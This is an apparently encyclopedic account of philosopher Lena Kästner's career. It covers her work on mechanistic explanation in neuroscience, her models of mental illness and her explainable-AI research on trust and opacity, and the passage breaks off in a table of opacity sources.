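# Lena Kästner's career and work, from the philosophy of neuroscience to explainable AI

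## Education, academic posts and present roles

Lena Kästner is a German philosopher of science and mind. Since 2022 she has been professor of philosophy, computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of Bayreuth. She trained in cognitive science and brain imaging before taking a doctorate in philosophy, and she has published on sign language, mental illness and machine learning. Most of this work concerns what it takes to explain a complex system that thinks or seems to think. On her Bayreuth staff page, *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner*, she gives her speciality as scientific explanation, particularly of natural and artificial cognition.

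Readers need two terms to follow Kästner's work. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce or make up a phenomenon. For example, the heart's chambers and valves contract and close in sequence to pump blood. Many neuroscientists look for the mechanisms behind abilities such as recognising a face. An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths over many examples until the network's outputs are mostly right.

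Trained networks are opaque partly because nobody writes down the rules they end up following. A system is opaque to a person who does not know the elements of it that matter for their purposes, so opacity varies from person to person. A patient may want to know which symptoms counted towards a diagnosis, and the engineer who maintains the diagnostic software may want to know why it fails on scans from one hospital. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its supporters hope that it will also help to make those systems safe and fair. Kästner wrote of a "veritable XAI-hype" in the abstract of her July 2025 lecture, *Responsible AI*, and proposed to look at the field's limitations.

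### Osnabrück, London and Bochum

Kästner took a bachelor's degree in cognitive science at the University of Osnabrück and a master's in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. She then moved to philosophy and received her doctorate from Ruhr University Bochum in 2014. According to a University of Bayreuth profile, her dissertation was titled "Philosophy of Cognitive Neuroscience: Causal Explanations, Mechanisms & Empirical Manipulations". It dealt with mechanistic explanation and the interventionist account of causation, which explains causes in terms of what would change if someone manipulated them. De Gruyter published her book of almost the same title in 2017.

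Kästner began publishing in philosophy several years before her doctorate. The earliest publication on her list is a 2009 conference paper with Sven Walter on extended cognition, the idea that thinking can take place partly outside the head, for instance in a notebook that someone relies on the way others rely on memory. In 2012 she and Walter wrote about the subject again, and she published an article with Leon de Bruin on embodied cognition, an approach that gives the body a role in thinking. She still lists the extended mind as one of her areas of specialisation.

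### The sign-language experiments

Alongside this philosophical work, Kästner helped run brain-imaging experiments in London and co-authored two papers based on them. Both concern the phonology of sign languages. Much as a spoken word is made up of sounds, a sign is made up of the shape of the hand, its location relative to the body, and its movement. Phonology covers the patterns in which a language combines such parts.

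Cardin, Orfanidou and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring different phonological parameters of sign language engages the same cortical language*, investigated whether the brain areas that process the look of a sign also process its phonology. They tested 15 deaf people who had grown up with British Sign Language, 10 deaf people who had never learned to sign, and 18 hearing people who knew no sign language. Participants watched videos of single signs, each two or three seconds long, in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Before every block of eight videos, a picture showed either a handshape or a location on the body, and participants pressed a button whenever a video matched it.

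Some videos showed British signs. Others showed Swedish signs that British signers do not use but that would be possible in British Sign Language, and others showed invented gestures that broke the rules of both languages or combined their elements in ways that neither language does. People who know no sign language can do the task as a plain matching exercise, so the researchers could compare the groups to separate perceiving a moving hand from processing language.

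Watching for a handshape and watching for a location engaged different perceptual networks but the same language areas. Whether a sign had a meaning for the viewer made no difference. In all groups, however, the invented gestures, which broke linguistic rules, produced stronger activity in a network that responds to the sight of other people's actions, and participants took longer to respond to them. In deaf signers alone, activity also rose in the supramarginal gyrus, a region that also contributes to the phonology of speech. Cardin and colleagues suggested that languages may have the phonology they have because the brain can process it efficiently. That claim goes further than the scans show. Some of the invented gestures involved odd points of contact, such as a hand covering the signer's own eye, and a viewer might need extra effort to process those whether or not they broke linguistic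 rules.

For the second paper, the team kept the videos and the task but changed the participants. Rudner, Orfanidou and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Supporting Phoneme Monitoring Are Modulated by Phonology but Not Lexicality*, compared 14 deaf native signers of British Sign Language with 16 deaf native signers of Swedish Sign Language, although the reported results cover only 28 people. The signs of each language were now meaningful to one group and meaningless to the other, so a difference between meaningful and meaningless signs could not come from the videos themselves. After the scan, participants reviewed all the signs and said which they knew, and the researchers dropped any that did not fit their category. This mattered because the British signers recognised on average 11 of the 48 Swedish signs.

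The researchers again found no significant effect of meaning, and invented gestures again produced more activity than real but unfamiliar signs. Earlier experiments with spoken words had found an effect of meaning in similar tasks. Rudner and colleagues think spelling may explain the discrepancy, since listeners can convert the sounds of a known word into letters, whereas sign languages have no written form. Unexpectedly, the British group also showed more activity near an area of the left occipital cortex that processes motion. The researchers tentatively attributed this to differences between British and Swedish deaf education.

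The second paper is a partly independent check on the first, because the 2016 analysis had already included the British signers' scans. Only the Swedish data were new to the comparison, and an experiment with 28 people can easily miss a small effect.

According to the statement of contributions in the 2019 paper, Kästner helped to collect the data and analysed them with Velia Cardin, while five of her co-authors designed the study. The team had already used scans of both the British and Swedish signers in a 2013 paper, so the laboratory work came before she finished her doctorate. She therefore had first-hand experience of performing experimental manipulations while she was writing about what scientists can learn from them, which is uncommon among philosophers of neuroscience.

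### Berlin, Saarbrücken and Tilburg

After her doctorate, Kästner began postdoctoral work at the Berlin School of Mind and Brain, part of Humboldt University. She had joined Humboldt by 2016, when the sign-language paper listed it and University College London as her affiliations. In Berlin she became interested in mental illness and how scientists model it. The University of Bayreuth also mentions research periods in St. Louis, London, Bochum, San Diego and Canberra before her next appointment, but gives no dates for them.

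Kästner was a junior professor at Saarland University in Saarbrücken from 2019 to 2022. Germany introduced junior professorships in 2002 as a quicker way to a full professorship. Traditionally, German academics first had to complete a Habilitation, a second major piece of research after the doctorate, usually while working under an established professor. A junior professor teaches and runs research independently from the start. The contract normally lasts up to six years, with an evaluation about halfway through, and not every post leads to a permanent one at the same university.

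Kästner says she turned to the philosophy of AI at Saarland. Saarland University's *List of publications* shows that she also kept up her older interests. With Ahmad Yaman Abdin and Claus Jacob, she wrote a paper in 2020 on the different things pharmacy researchers mean by "mechanism", and another in 2021 on metallothioneins, a family of proteins that bind metals. Also in 2021, she and seven co-authors published a much more programmatic article on what various groups of people want from explainable AI.

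Before going to Bayreuth, she was briefly an assistant professor of philosophy of science, with a specialisation in data and digital society, at Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

### The Bayreuth professorship

In 2022, Kästner took up a newly created professorship at the University of Bayreuth. The university's description of the professorship, *Prof. Dr. Kästner*, gives her current focus as cognitive architectures in natural and artificially intelligent systems, meaning how the components of a thinking system fit together. It lists psychopathology, machine learning models and explainable AI as particular interests. The combination makes sense if one thinks of her as a philosopher of explanation who has added AI to the systems she already studied.

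Speaking to the University of Bayreuth about the purpose of her job, Kästner raised the question of how society wants to regulate AI and what it values. She said her own work comes a step before the law, because people have to find ways to understand AI before they can know how they intend to use it. She also said that philosophers and computer scientists communicate in completely different ways, which she counted among the attractions of the post.

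Her first team, introduced in the University of Bayreuth's notice *Prof. Lena Kästner* (2022), had two postdoctoral researchers (Timo Speith and Astrid Schomäcker), two doctoral candidates (Barney Crook and Roberta Cubisino), a student assistant (Leon Weiser) and an administrator (Sonja Weber). Together they had backgrounds in computer science, neuroscience, cognitive science and philosophy. They planned to teach experimental methods, the philosophy of mind and of science, AI, and how to make machines explainable. Speith and Schomäcker had already published with Kästner in 2021, so part of the group's collaboration dates from her Saarland years. Crook, who publishes as Barnaby Crook, later co-wrote with her the 2024 paper that compares the study of AI systems with biology.

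In February 2024 the University of Bayreuth announced a master's programme in philosophy and computer science, with the first students to start that winter. The university's *New Master's degree programme* (2024) describes a four-semester course taught in English. Students examine ethical and epistemological questions about modern computer systems, and the social, political and legal consequences of using them. They also learn programming, machine learning and data analysis, in theory and in practice. Kästner coordinates the programme, and the university's *Faculty* page lists her as its head and names twelve other professors. Five of them are philosophers, and the rest come from fields including digital health, materials science and business informatics.

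She has a second cross-faculty role in the Research Center for AI in Science & Society (RAIS²), which Bayreuth set up in July 2024 to connect people who develop, use or study AI across the university. The University of Bayreuth (2024) divided the centre into six areas, most of which apply AI to a science or an industry, and gave Kästner "AI in Society", which covers the effects of widespread AI use on modern life. She has since become the centre's deputy director. Its *Board* page lists her and Niklas Kühl, a professor of business informatics who works on human-centred AI and algorithmic fairness, as the directorate, and Speith as a member of the management.

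Outside Bayreuth, Kästner is vice-president of the German Society for Philosophy of Science (GWP). Philosophers of science founded the society in 2011, and it holds a conference every three years. She held this office and her roles at RAIS² and in the master's programme in July 2025, and still held them in June 2026. By then she had finished leading the project Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) and was principal investigator of a project on deepfakes in criminal prosecution. She has also been a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute, working on AI regulation, according to its page *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner*.

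The University of Bayreuth scheduled a fifteen-minute public talk by Kästner for 25 June 2026 on whether AI systems think or only seem to. Her title in *We provide answers*, the university's announcement of the evening, is "(What) Do Claude, ChatGPT and Co Think? On the Chinese Room and Stochastic Parrots". The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, so well that people outside the room think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols does not amount to understanding them. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues and describes a language model that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning. The talk was also to cover the risks of misinformation and manipulated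 opinion.

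## How cognitive neuroscience explains

Cognitive neuroscientists explain abilities such as memory by finding out what in the brain is responsible for them. Kästner's dissertation, which became the book *Philosophy of Cognitive Neuroscience* (2017), is about how experiments can show this. She examined an account that combines two theories. In 2003, James Woodward set out what it is for one thing to cause another and what sort of experiment would reveal it. Carl Craver, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, used Woodward's notion of an experiment to define what makes something a working part of a mechanism. Kästner argued that the notion is unsuited to this purpose, and that scientists also learn a good deal from experiments that fall outside it.

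### Interventions and working parts

According to Kästner's chapter *The Interventionist View*, the basic intuition behind Woodward's theory is that causes make a difference. Researchers can test whether X causes Y by changing X and seeing what happens to Y. But some ways of changing X may also affect Y by another route, so Woodward set four conditions that an intervention must meet. *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (Kistler 2025) quotes them in full. They are easiest to follow in a drug trial where a random draw (the intervention, I) decides who takes a drug (X) and researchers record who recovers (Y).

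1. I causes X: the draw settles who takes the drug.
2. I overrides the other causes of X: patients cannot get the drug on their own initiative.
3. I affects Y only by way of X: winning the draw does not itself make people feel better, which is why the others get a placebo.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that bypasses X: the draw does not favour younger patients.

X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything off the path from the intervention through X to Y stays fixed.

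Craver wanted to define constitutive relevance, the relation between a mechanism's working part and the whole mechanism's behaviour, which the part helps make up. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* uses a standard example, a mouse in a Morris water maze, which is a pool of opaque liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. The mouse has to remember where the platform is, and its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, produces maps of the surroundings. On Craver's test, the activity of the hippocampus (H) is constitutively relevant to the mouse's navigating (N) if H is part of N, some ideal intervention on H changes N, and some ideal intervention on N changes H. Philosophers call the two-way requirement mutual manipulability.

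Neuroscientists run experiments in both directions. In a bottom-up experiment, they damage or suppress the hippocampus and see whether the mouse loses its way. In a top-down experiment, they set the mouse swimming and record from its hippocampus. The sign-language studies that Kästner worked on in London were also top-down.

Craver and most other philosophers of mechanisms hold that constitutive relevance is not a kind of causation. A cause is normally separate from its effect and comes before it, but the hippocampus is inside the mouse and works during the swim.

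### Why the two theories do not fit

The problem arises in the top-down experiment. Suppose researchers put the mouse in the pool, it starts to navigate, and activity in its hippocampus changes. For putting the mouse in the pool to be an intervention on N with respect to H, it must affect H only through N. But the mouse's navigating cannot change unless at least one of the parts that make it up changes, a form of dependence that philosophers call supervenience. If N and H change together, either N caused H, H caused N, or the researchers' action caused both. Craver rules out causation between a part and its whole, so the researchers' action must have changed H directly as well as changing N. This breaks the third condition, so the action was not an intervention in Woodward's sense.

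Better techniques would not help, because the obstacle lies in the definitions. Baumgartner and Gebharter concluded in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that Craver's test, taken literally, implies that nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything. The alternative is to accept that constitution is a form of causation, as Bert Leuridan argued in 2012, but few philosophers of mechanisms have followed him. The bottom-up half of the test may well still work, since a part can change without any change in the whole.

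*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, replies that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so the critics must have gone wrong somewhere. But the critics can agree that these experiments take place and are informative. They object that Woodward's theory does not explain why the experiments are informative.

Woodward himself published a repair in 2015. It allows an intervention on X to also change whatever X supervenes on, so putting the mouse in the pool can count as an intervention on its navigating even though it changes the hippocampus directly. But he relaxed his definition of causation to match, and on the new definition the navigating causes the hippocampal activity, so a constitutive relation again counts as a causal one.

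In *The Unsuccessful Marriage*, her chapter on combining Craver's account with Woodward's, Kästner concludes that Craver describes well how neuroscientists work across levels, but that his account depends on Woodward's concepts, and Woodward's interventions cannot handle the relation between levels. *Intervening into mechanisms* (2018), a review article she wrote with Lise Marie Andersen, surveys the obstacles to combining the two and some of the proposed solutions.

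### Difference making and mere interactions

Kästner's first answer, proposed in the chapter *Fixing Interventionism*, is difference making interventionism. On this view, if changing one factor changes another, there is some explanatory dependence between them, but it need not be causal. The researchers with the mouse can then conclude from both experiments that hippocampal activity and navigating depend on each other, without yet deciding what sort of dependence it is.

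Kästner keeps Woodward's repair but drops the label "causation", which was its only mistake. This also lets top-down experiments count as evidence without changing what neuroscientists do. However, manipulation alone no longer separates a mechanism's causes from its parts. Kästner accepts this limitation. In *Identifying Causes in Psychiatry*, a 2018 conference paper that applies the idea to psychiatry, she wrote that it detects relevance in general and needs additional heuristics.

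Her version faces a further difficulty if it relies on Woodward's exemption for the things that make up the whole. For example, lowering a mouse into a pool also cools its skin. Researchers can tell whether this side effect is harmless only if they already know whether skin temperature is part of navigating, which is the kind of question the experiment was supposed to settle.

Her second answer is to look beyond interventions. In *Interventionism's Short-Sightedness*, Kästner argues that Woodward's analysis would be incomplete even as an account of how scientists find causes, because it considers only one kind of experiment. It neglects what she calls, in a chapter of that name, "mere interactions", which are experimental manipulations that are informative without being interventions in Woodward's sense. The book's longest chapter is a catalogue of experiments that illustrates their use.

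Researchers stain brain tissue, for example, to make cells visible and learn from their shapes and positions how the tissue is organised. The stain affects the tissue, but the researchers are not changing one factor to see whether another responds. Brain scans of people at rest fit Woodward's model even less well. The researchers give participants no task, record blood oxygen across the brain over time, and calculate which regions' levels rise and fall together.

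Such methods have limits. A stained cell may contribute nothing to the ability under study, and activity in two regions may rise and fall together because a third drives both. But these methods show where things are and when they are active, which difference making interventionism does not. If an experimenter already knows that hippocampal activity and navigating depend on each other, learning that one takes place within the other, and at the same time, is a good reason to call the dependence constitutive. Kästner's two answers are therefore stronger in combination.

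### Rival repairs

Other philosophers tried to save more of Craver's test. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation*, made the problem part of the test. Woodward calls an intervention "fat-handed" if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses its target. Romero proposed that experiments that reveal constitutive relevance are always fat-handed. On his criterion, every intervention on the navigating also changes some component directly, and every intervention on a component also changes the navigating. This gets rid of causation between levels, but the criterion looks too strict, because a mouse may well lose a few hippocampal cells and swim exactly as before.

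Baumgartner and Gebharter require only the top-down half, that every intervention on the whole must also be an intervention on one of its parts. They also add time to Woodward's theory, so that X counts as a cause of Y only if X changes first. Since a whole and its parts change together, constitution no longer counts as causation. But as Baumgartner and Gebharter acknowledge, mutual manipulability then stops being evidence of constitution, because the hippocampal activity and the navigating could be two effects of the same intervention. They respond with an inference to the best explanation. If nobody can ever change the whole without changing some of its parts, the best explanation is that the parts make it up. The inference is reasonable, but its premise concerns every possible intervention, and researchers can try only some of them.

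Krickel divides the phenomenon into stages. An early stage of a mouse's swim can cause activity in the hippocampus, which can cause a later stage. These are ordinary causal relations between separate events, and ordinary interventions can reveal them. The hippocampus is still constitutively relevant to the swim as a whole, and that relation is not causal. Her account keeps more of Woodward's and Craver's ideas than the other proposals do. But it implies that the behaviour of a whole can cause changes in its parts, which many philosophers think is impossible if the physical causes at the lower level are already sufficient. Krickel acknowledges this objection but does not answer it in the paper. She also grants in a footnote, citing Kästner, that non-interventionist studies are crucial in the life sciences.

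In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018) allow an intervention to affect several levels at once, as long as it directly causes at most one behaviour on each level below that of the whole. On their account, if such an intervention changes a part and the whole simultaneously, the part is a constituent. Kistler objects that this condition generally fails in biological systems, where mechanisms contain chains of activities and several parallel activities. He adds that experimenters do not normally try to detect two activities at the same moment.

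Craver has also changed his view. In 2021 he, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies on the causal path between the mechanism's input and its output. Kistler thinks this eliminates levels and leaves only chains of causes at a supposed bottom level.

Kistler holds that experiments directly reveal only causal relations, although these can involve things at different levels. Scientists first build a separate causal model for each suspected part, using both top-down and bottom-up experiments, and then merge these models using what they know about where and when everything happens. In the mouse's case, researchers would learn that being placed in the pool affects the hippocampus, and that the hippocampus affects whether the mouse reaches the platform. They would have to merge the models to learn that the hippocampal activity is part of the navigating.

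The dispute was still open in December 2025. Most participants agree that Craver's original test fails if Woodward's 2003 definition is taken literally, and no replacement is generally accepted. Kistler and Kästner disagree about whether a top-down experiment directly shows a causal relation or a dependence that may not be causal. The difference is smaller in practice, because on both views an experimenter needs information about space and time before calling anything a constituent.

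### Perspectives and patterns

The book includes an excursus on "a perspectival view", an idea Kästner soon developed further. Mechanisms contain parts that are themselves mechanisms, and philosophers usually describe the result as a hierarchy of levels. But these levels order things only within a single mechanism. In *Integrating mechanistic explanations through epistemic perspectives* (2018), Kästner argued that they cannot bring together observations from different sciences. She suggested considering researchers' perspectives instead. For instance, when studying a nerve impulse, an electrophysiologist sees a spike in an electrode recording, while a molecular neurobiologist sees a sequence of phases in which particular molecules are released. Neither perspective needs to be on a higher level than the other.

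That leaves the question of what makes the various perspectives views of the same thing. In *Discovering Patterns* (2019), Kästner and Philipp Haueis, a philosopher of science at Bielefeld, tried to answer it, and so joined a long debate about what makes an explanation good. One camp stresses "ontic" norms, under which an explanation must describe the causal structure accurately, and as completely as its purpose requires. Another stresses the "epistemic" norm of making the phenomenon intelligible. Kästner and Haueis argue that neither kind of norm is useful in research without the other. A simplifying assumption succeeds or fails only when researchers apply it to a real system, and they can't check a description against a system without some way of making sense of the results.

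Their account builds on work by the philosopher John Haugeland. A pattern is both an orderly arrangement in the world and something that a suitably skilled observer can recognise. Haugeland distinguishes outer recognition (telling that a pattern is there) from inner recognition (telling whether a given element fits it), and an observer can get one right and the other wrong. A mason may correctly see that there is a brick wall but mistake how its bricks are laid, or may identify the arrangement correctly and then discover that the bricks are printed on wallpaper.

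Scientists do this collectively, in what Kästner and Haueis call a pattern recognition practice, in which a research community coordinates its use of shared concepts, tools and skills to find robust patterns in a system. Its members usually begin by characterising a phenomenon. They then introduce operations that track particular parts, such as using a fine glass electrode to measure the current through an ion channel. Modellers and experimenters may track the same channel in different ways, and if their findings conflict, they have to resolve the conflict.

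Their main historical example is the PaJaMo experiment of 1959. Arthur Pardee and colleagues inserted a working gene into *E. coli* bacteria that lacked it, and the bacteria began to make the corresponding protein much sooner than the accepted model allowed. Replication made an experimental error unlikely. Some biochemists, including Sol Spiegelman, wanted to keep the model and adjust the speed of protein synthesis in it. Molecular biologists such as James Watson and Sydney Brenner wanted to add a new kind of molecule, messenger RNA, and they turned out to be right. The measurement alone was not enough to choose between the two proposals. One side wanted a more accurate description of the known parts and the other wanted a more complete list of parts, so both could appeal to an ontic norm. Kästner and Haueis argue that epistemic considerations have to guide the choice.

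Kästner and Haueis are realists about a mechanism's parts, but they hold that the boundaries of the whole mechanism depend partly on the practice that investigates it. This risks circularity, because they also distinguish practices by the mechanisms they investigate. They admit that one can often distinguish practices clearly only in retrospect. In *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, Oleksowicz (2023) adopted their distinction between general norms and the specific constraints that put them into effect, and agreed that science needs norms of both kinds. In their later paper on visual processing, *Mechanistic inquiry and scientific pursuit* (2022), Haueis and Kästner examined why it can be rational to pursue several models of the same phenomenon at once.

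### A layered model of mental illness

Psychiatry is a hard test for all these ideas because genes, brain activity, symptoms and a person's circumstances can all matter at once. One influential response, promoted by the US National Institute of Mental Health since about 2010, is to treat mental illnesses as disorders of brain circuits. In *Modeling psychopathology*, Kästner (2022) considers this too narrow and asks what a better model would have to do.

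She lists eight requirements for a model. It should include different kinds of factors, specify which variables matter and at what scales, and stay simple enough to use. It should also show how its elements are related, capture change over time, make clear how far it generalises beyond individual patients, and help clinicians with diagnosis or treatment. Kästner then compares six types of model and finds a trade-off, in that models that include many kinds of factors generally give no guidance on which variables to choose or how complex the model should be, and those that do give guidance manage it by leaving out most factors.

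Symptom networks illustrate the second problem. Each symptom is a point, or node, and lines show which symptoms affect which. Fatigue may lower someone's mood, low mood may keep them awake brooding, and the lost sleep makes them more tired. A doctor can test one of these links by prescribing a sleeping pill and watching what happens to the other symptoms. But the network leaves out genes, brain connections and the patient's job.

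Kästner's proposal starts from multiplexes, which are networks made of networks. In a temporal multiplex, every layer contains the same nodes at a different time. In a multifactorial multiplex, every layer contains a different kind of factor, such as genes, brain connectivity or symptoms. She combines the two into a "4D multiplex", a series of multifactorial multiplexes, one for each period of time. Each node then has three coordinates: its variable, its layer and the time it was measured. A line can join any two nodes, so the model could link the loss of a job in January to insomnia in February, and that insomnia to a change in brain connectivity in March.

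The meaning of such a line is much less clear. Some lines would stand for causes, while others would connect a symptom to the brain activity that underlies it, the whole-part relation that caused so much trouble in her dissertation. The extra dimension does not help solve a problem Kästner points out: machine learning can find statistical links in large data sets, but a statistical link does not determine which relation produced it, or even whether there is a real relation at all.

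Her solution is to add constraints from outside the model. Available data, measuring techniques and the researchers' own questions will limit which variables go in, and mathematical tools from the study of complex systems can help connect processes that run at different speeds. This is realistic about how scientists work, but it makes the case for 4D multiplexes harder to assess, because much of any model's success would be due to the constraints. When Kästner wrote the paper, she knew of no concrete multifactorial multiplex for any specific psychiatric disorder. The closest was a six-layer model by Fred Hasselman, which tracked mostly psychological variables such as mood and sleep quality over time to find early warning signs of illness.

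A model that a machine-learning algorithm builds from so much data may also be too complicated for a psychiatrist to understand. Kästner proposes borrowing methods from explainable AI, which could translate the patterns the algorithm finds into something a clinician can act on. She adds that researchers have only begun to apply these methods to models of mental illness.

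## What explainable AI should do for society

Kästner proposed that psychiatrists borrow methods from explainable AI to help them understand what they study. People who want AI to be safe or fair often expect much more from the same methods. Kästner led a research project, Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), on whether that expectation is justified. It studied the link between explanations and societal desiderata, meaning what society wants of AI systems, such as safety, fairness and trustworthiness.

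### The EIS project

The idea came out of "Ethics for Nerds", a lecture course that the computer scientist Holger Hermanns developed at Saarland University with Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz, and that they first offered in 2016. In *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, Saarland University's press release about the project, Baum recalled noticing through the lecture that a range of demands on AI seemed to depend on people understanding it. He wanted to know why, and whether the methods computer scientists were producing could provide that understanding.

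The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research in two stages. A planning grant of €149,900 ran from April to December 2019, according to the foundation's database entry, *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*. The full grant ran from May 2021 to May 2024. The foundation lists it at €1,859,990, although the press release had put it at around €1.5 million. EIS was one of eight alliances that shared about €12 million for research on AI and society, according to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*.

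Kästner headed a team from four disciplines. Hermanns covered computer science, Markus Langer psychology and Georg Borges law. The philosophers were Kästner and Ulla Wessels at Saarland and Eva Schmidt at Dortmund. Schmidt and her doctoral student Sara Mann worked on how explanations foster trust and responsibility. The team ran a workshop series with partners in Cambridge, Delft and Hannover. The website of Explainable Intelligent Systems lists a "context-sensitive framework for explainability" as a major goal, on the grounds that an explanation that works for one person in one situation may fail elsewhere.

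### From an explanation to a satisfied demand

The outline of that framework appeared as a preprint in February 2021, before the full grant began. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and six colleagues, including Kästner, complained that computer scientists kept inventing explanation methods without checking whether they helped anyone but developers (Langer, Oster et al., 2021). They proposed a four-step model in which a method yields information about an AI system, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person's desiderata are satisfied. Context can interfere with this process. For example, someone under time pressure may learn nothing from an explanation that would help them if they had more time.

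The model sorts people into five classes of stakeholder. Developers build a system, deployers decide where to use it, users work with its outputs, affected parties are subject to the resulting decisions, and regulators set the rules. One person can belong to several classes. The scheme has been useful to other researchers, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts it to examine how explanations can help meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

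Langer and colleagues found 29 desiderata in more than 100 publications, ranging from accuracy and privacy to informed consent. Most of those publications claimed that XAI would help, but few had tested whether it did.

They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. It is substantially satisfied if the system has the property people want, and epistemically satisfied if people can tell whether it does. Explanations always bear on epistemic satisfaction, but they may do little for substantial satisfaction, since knowing that a system is unfair does not make it fair.

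Suppose a company's screening software rejects a job applicant. She is an affected party, the recruiter who consults the software is a user, and the company is the deployer. The applicant wants fair treatment. Researchers using the model work backwards from that aim. They must first settle what "fair" means, perhaps that the software treats similar candidates alike, and then ask what she would need to understand to judge whether it treated her fairly. She would need to know which parts of her application counted against her, so the useful information might be a counterfactual, namely that the software would have passed her application if it had shown no two-year gap in employment.

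A computer scientist chooses a method only after that. This would have to be a local method, which explains single decisions. A regulator who wants to know how the software treats women in general would need a global one, which describes its overall behaviour. The computer scientist's method would probably also be post-hoc, meaning it extracts information from a finished system. The alternative is to build a system simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules, but such a system can be less accurate and often helps only experts.

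Researchers can test whether the applicant has understood the explanation by asking her to predict what the software would do with a slightly different application. If she can't, the explanation may have been too technical, or the method may be unable to produce the right information. If she can, and the gap was parental leave, she now has good reason to think the software is unfair. Somebody then has to change the software, because a better explanation won't make it fair.

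The company may also have reasons to keep quiet. Applicants who know what the software rewards can tailor their applications to it, so that it no longer selects the best candidates. Langer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of Langer's in which extra information about an automated selection system made people see the system as more transparent but accept it less. In such a case, a regulator who demands transparency and a company that wants acceptance cannot both be satisfied.

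The model is useful for locating the point where an explanation failed, but much less useful for predicting which explanation will succeed, because "context" includes the stakes, the workload, the reader's personality and whether other people are present. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can anticipate all of this, and they leave the answers to experiments.

### Trust and trustworthiness

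When Saarland University announced the full grant in 2020, Kästner said that "only if we understand why such systems make certain decisions can we trust them". As a psychological claim, this is doubtful, because people trust many things they do not understand. Her next paper on the subject also reported that understanding does not reliably produce trust.

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, quoted many researchers who assumed that explaining a system makes people trust it. They named this assumption the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis and compared it with the psychological evidence. Some studies supported it. But in experiments on hiring, telling people what information an AI system would analyse had both good and bad effects on attitudes such as perceived fairness. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, explaining an automated scheduling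 decision to healthcare workers made no difference to how just they found it. Kizilcec found that too much information reduced trust, and Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either had no effect on trust or reduced it.

This is enough to refute the hypothesis as a general rule, although some of the studies measured fairness or justice, which usually accompany trust but are different attitudes. Kästner and colleagues gave three plausible reasons for the results. A person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may not understand it. Lower trust is appropriate in the second case, for example when an explanation shows that screening software penalises parental leave.

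They therefore recommended that engineers aim for trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that someone has towards a system, while trustworthiness belongs to the system, though always relative to a person and a context. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if:

- (a) it works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing this, if they came to believe it.

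People can trust a system that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. A judge may rely on a racist risk-assessment program, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that he knows to be reliable. A system can also be trustworthy to one person and not to another. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to her friend the oncologist, who does not know how it works.

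Their practical argument for putting trustworthiness first is that designers have more control over it than over trust, which depends on advertising, past experience and what a person's friends think. They also argue on moral grounds that a bad system in a courtroom does more harm than a good one, whether or not anyone trusts it. And trust in a bad system is unlikely to last, since the system will sooner or later disappoint the people who relied on it.

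Explanations still matter because of condition (b). An accurate explanation can give the oncologist grounds for believing that the detector works, even if her feelings about it don't change. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a point about justification, which experiments on trust cannot settle. It also suggests a better reading of Kästner's 2020 statement, that people can trust AI *with good reason* only if they understand it.

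Even that reading is too strong, because someone can have good reasons to rely on a system without understanding it. If the oncologist learned that the detector had found 98 of 100 tumours in a careful trial at her own hospital, she would have grounds for relying on it without knowing how it works. The 2021 paper needs only the weaker claim that explanations often help. Its definition deliberately leaves "works properly" vague. Kästner and colleagues say that a hiring system works properly only if it is fair, even if its specification doesn't mention fairness, so anyone who applies the definition must first decide what fairness requires.

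Philosophers have also defended the link between explainability and trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as a willingness to do without monitoring, and connect the need to monitor a medical AI system with the justification for thinking it trustworthy. Their argument is about when trust is justified, so it is compatible with experiments in which explanations don't produce trust.

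Later reviews did not support the simple hypothesis. Many of the papers covered by *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) assumed that transparency or explainability builds trust, but their empirical results, where they had any, did not make clear when it does so or for whom. Few examined whether the explanations were accurate. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses the hypothesis by name and distinguishes between explanations that show a user when a prediction is right and those that show when it is wrong. An experiment that measures only increases in trust will count the second use as a failure.

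### Where opacity comes from

The company that sells the screening software may keep its workings secret, and then no XAI method could get the applicant her explanation. Kästner and her four co-authors had this sort of case in mind when they argued, in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023), that the right remedy depends on what makes a system opaque. They sorted the sources of opacity into eight kinds in three groups and suggested remedies for each.

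| Group | Source | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | A network has millions of interacting parameters | Simplify the model, or explain only what is relevant |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | A network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people | Translate the patterns into human concepts, or coin new ones |
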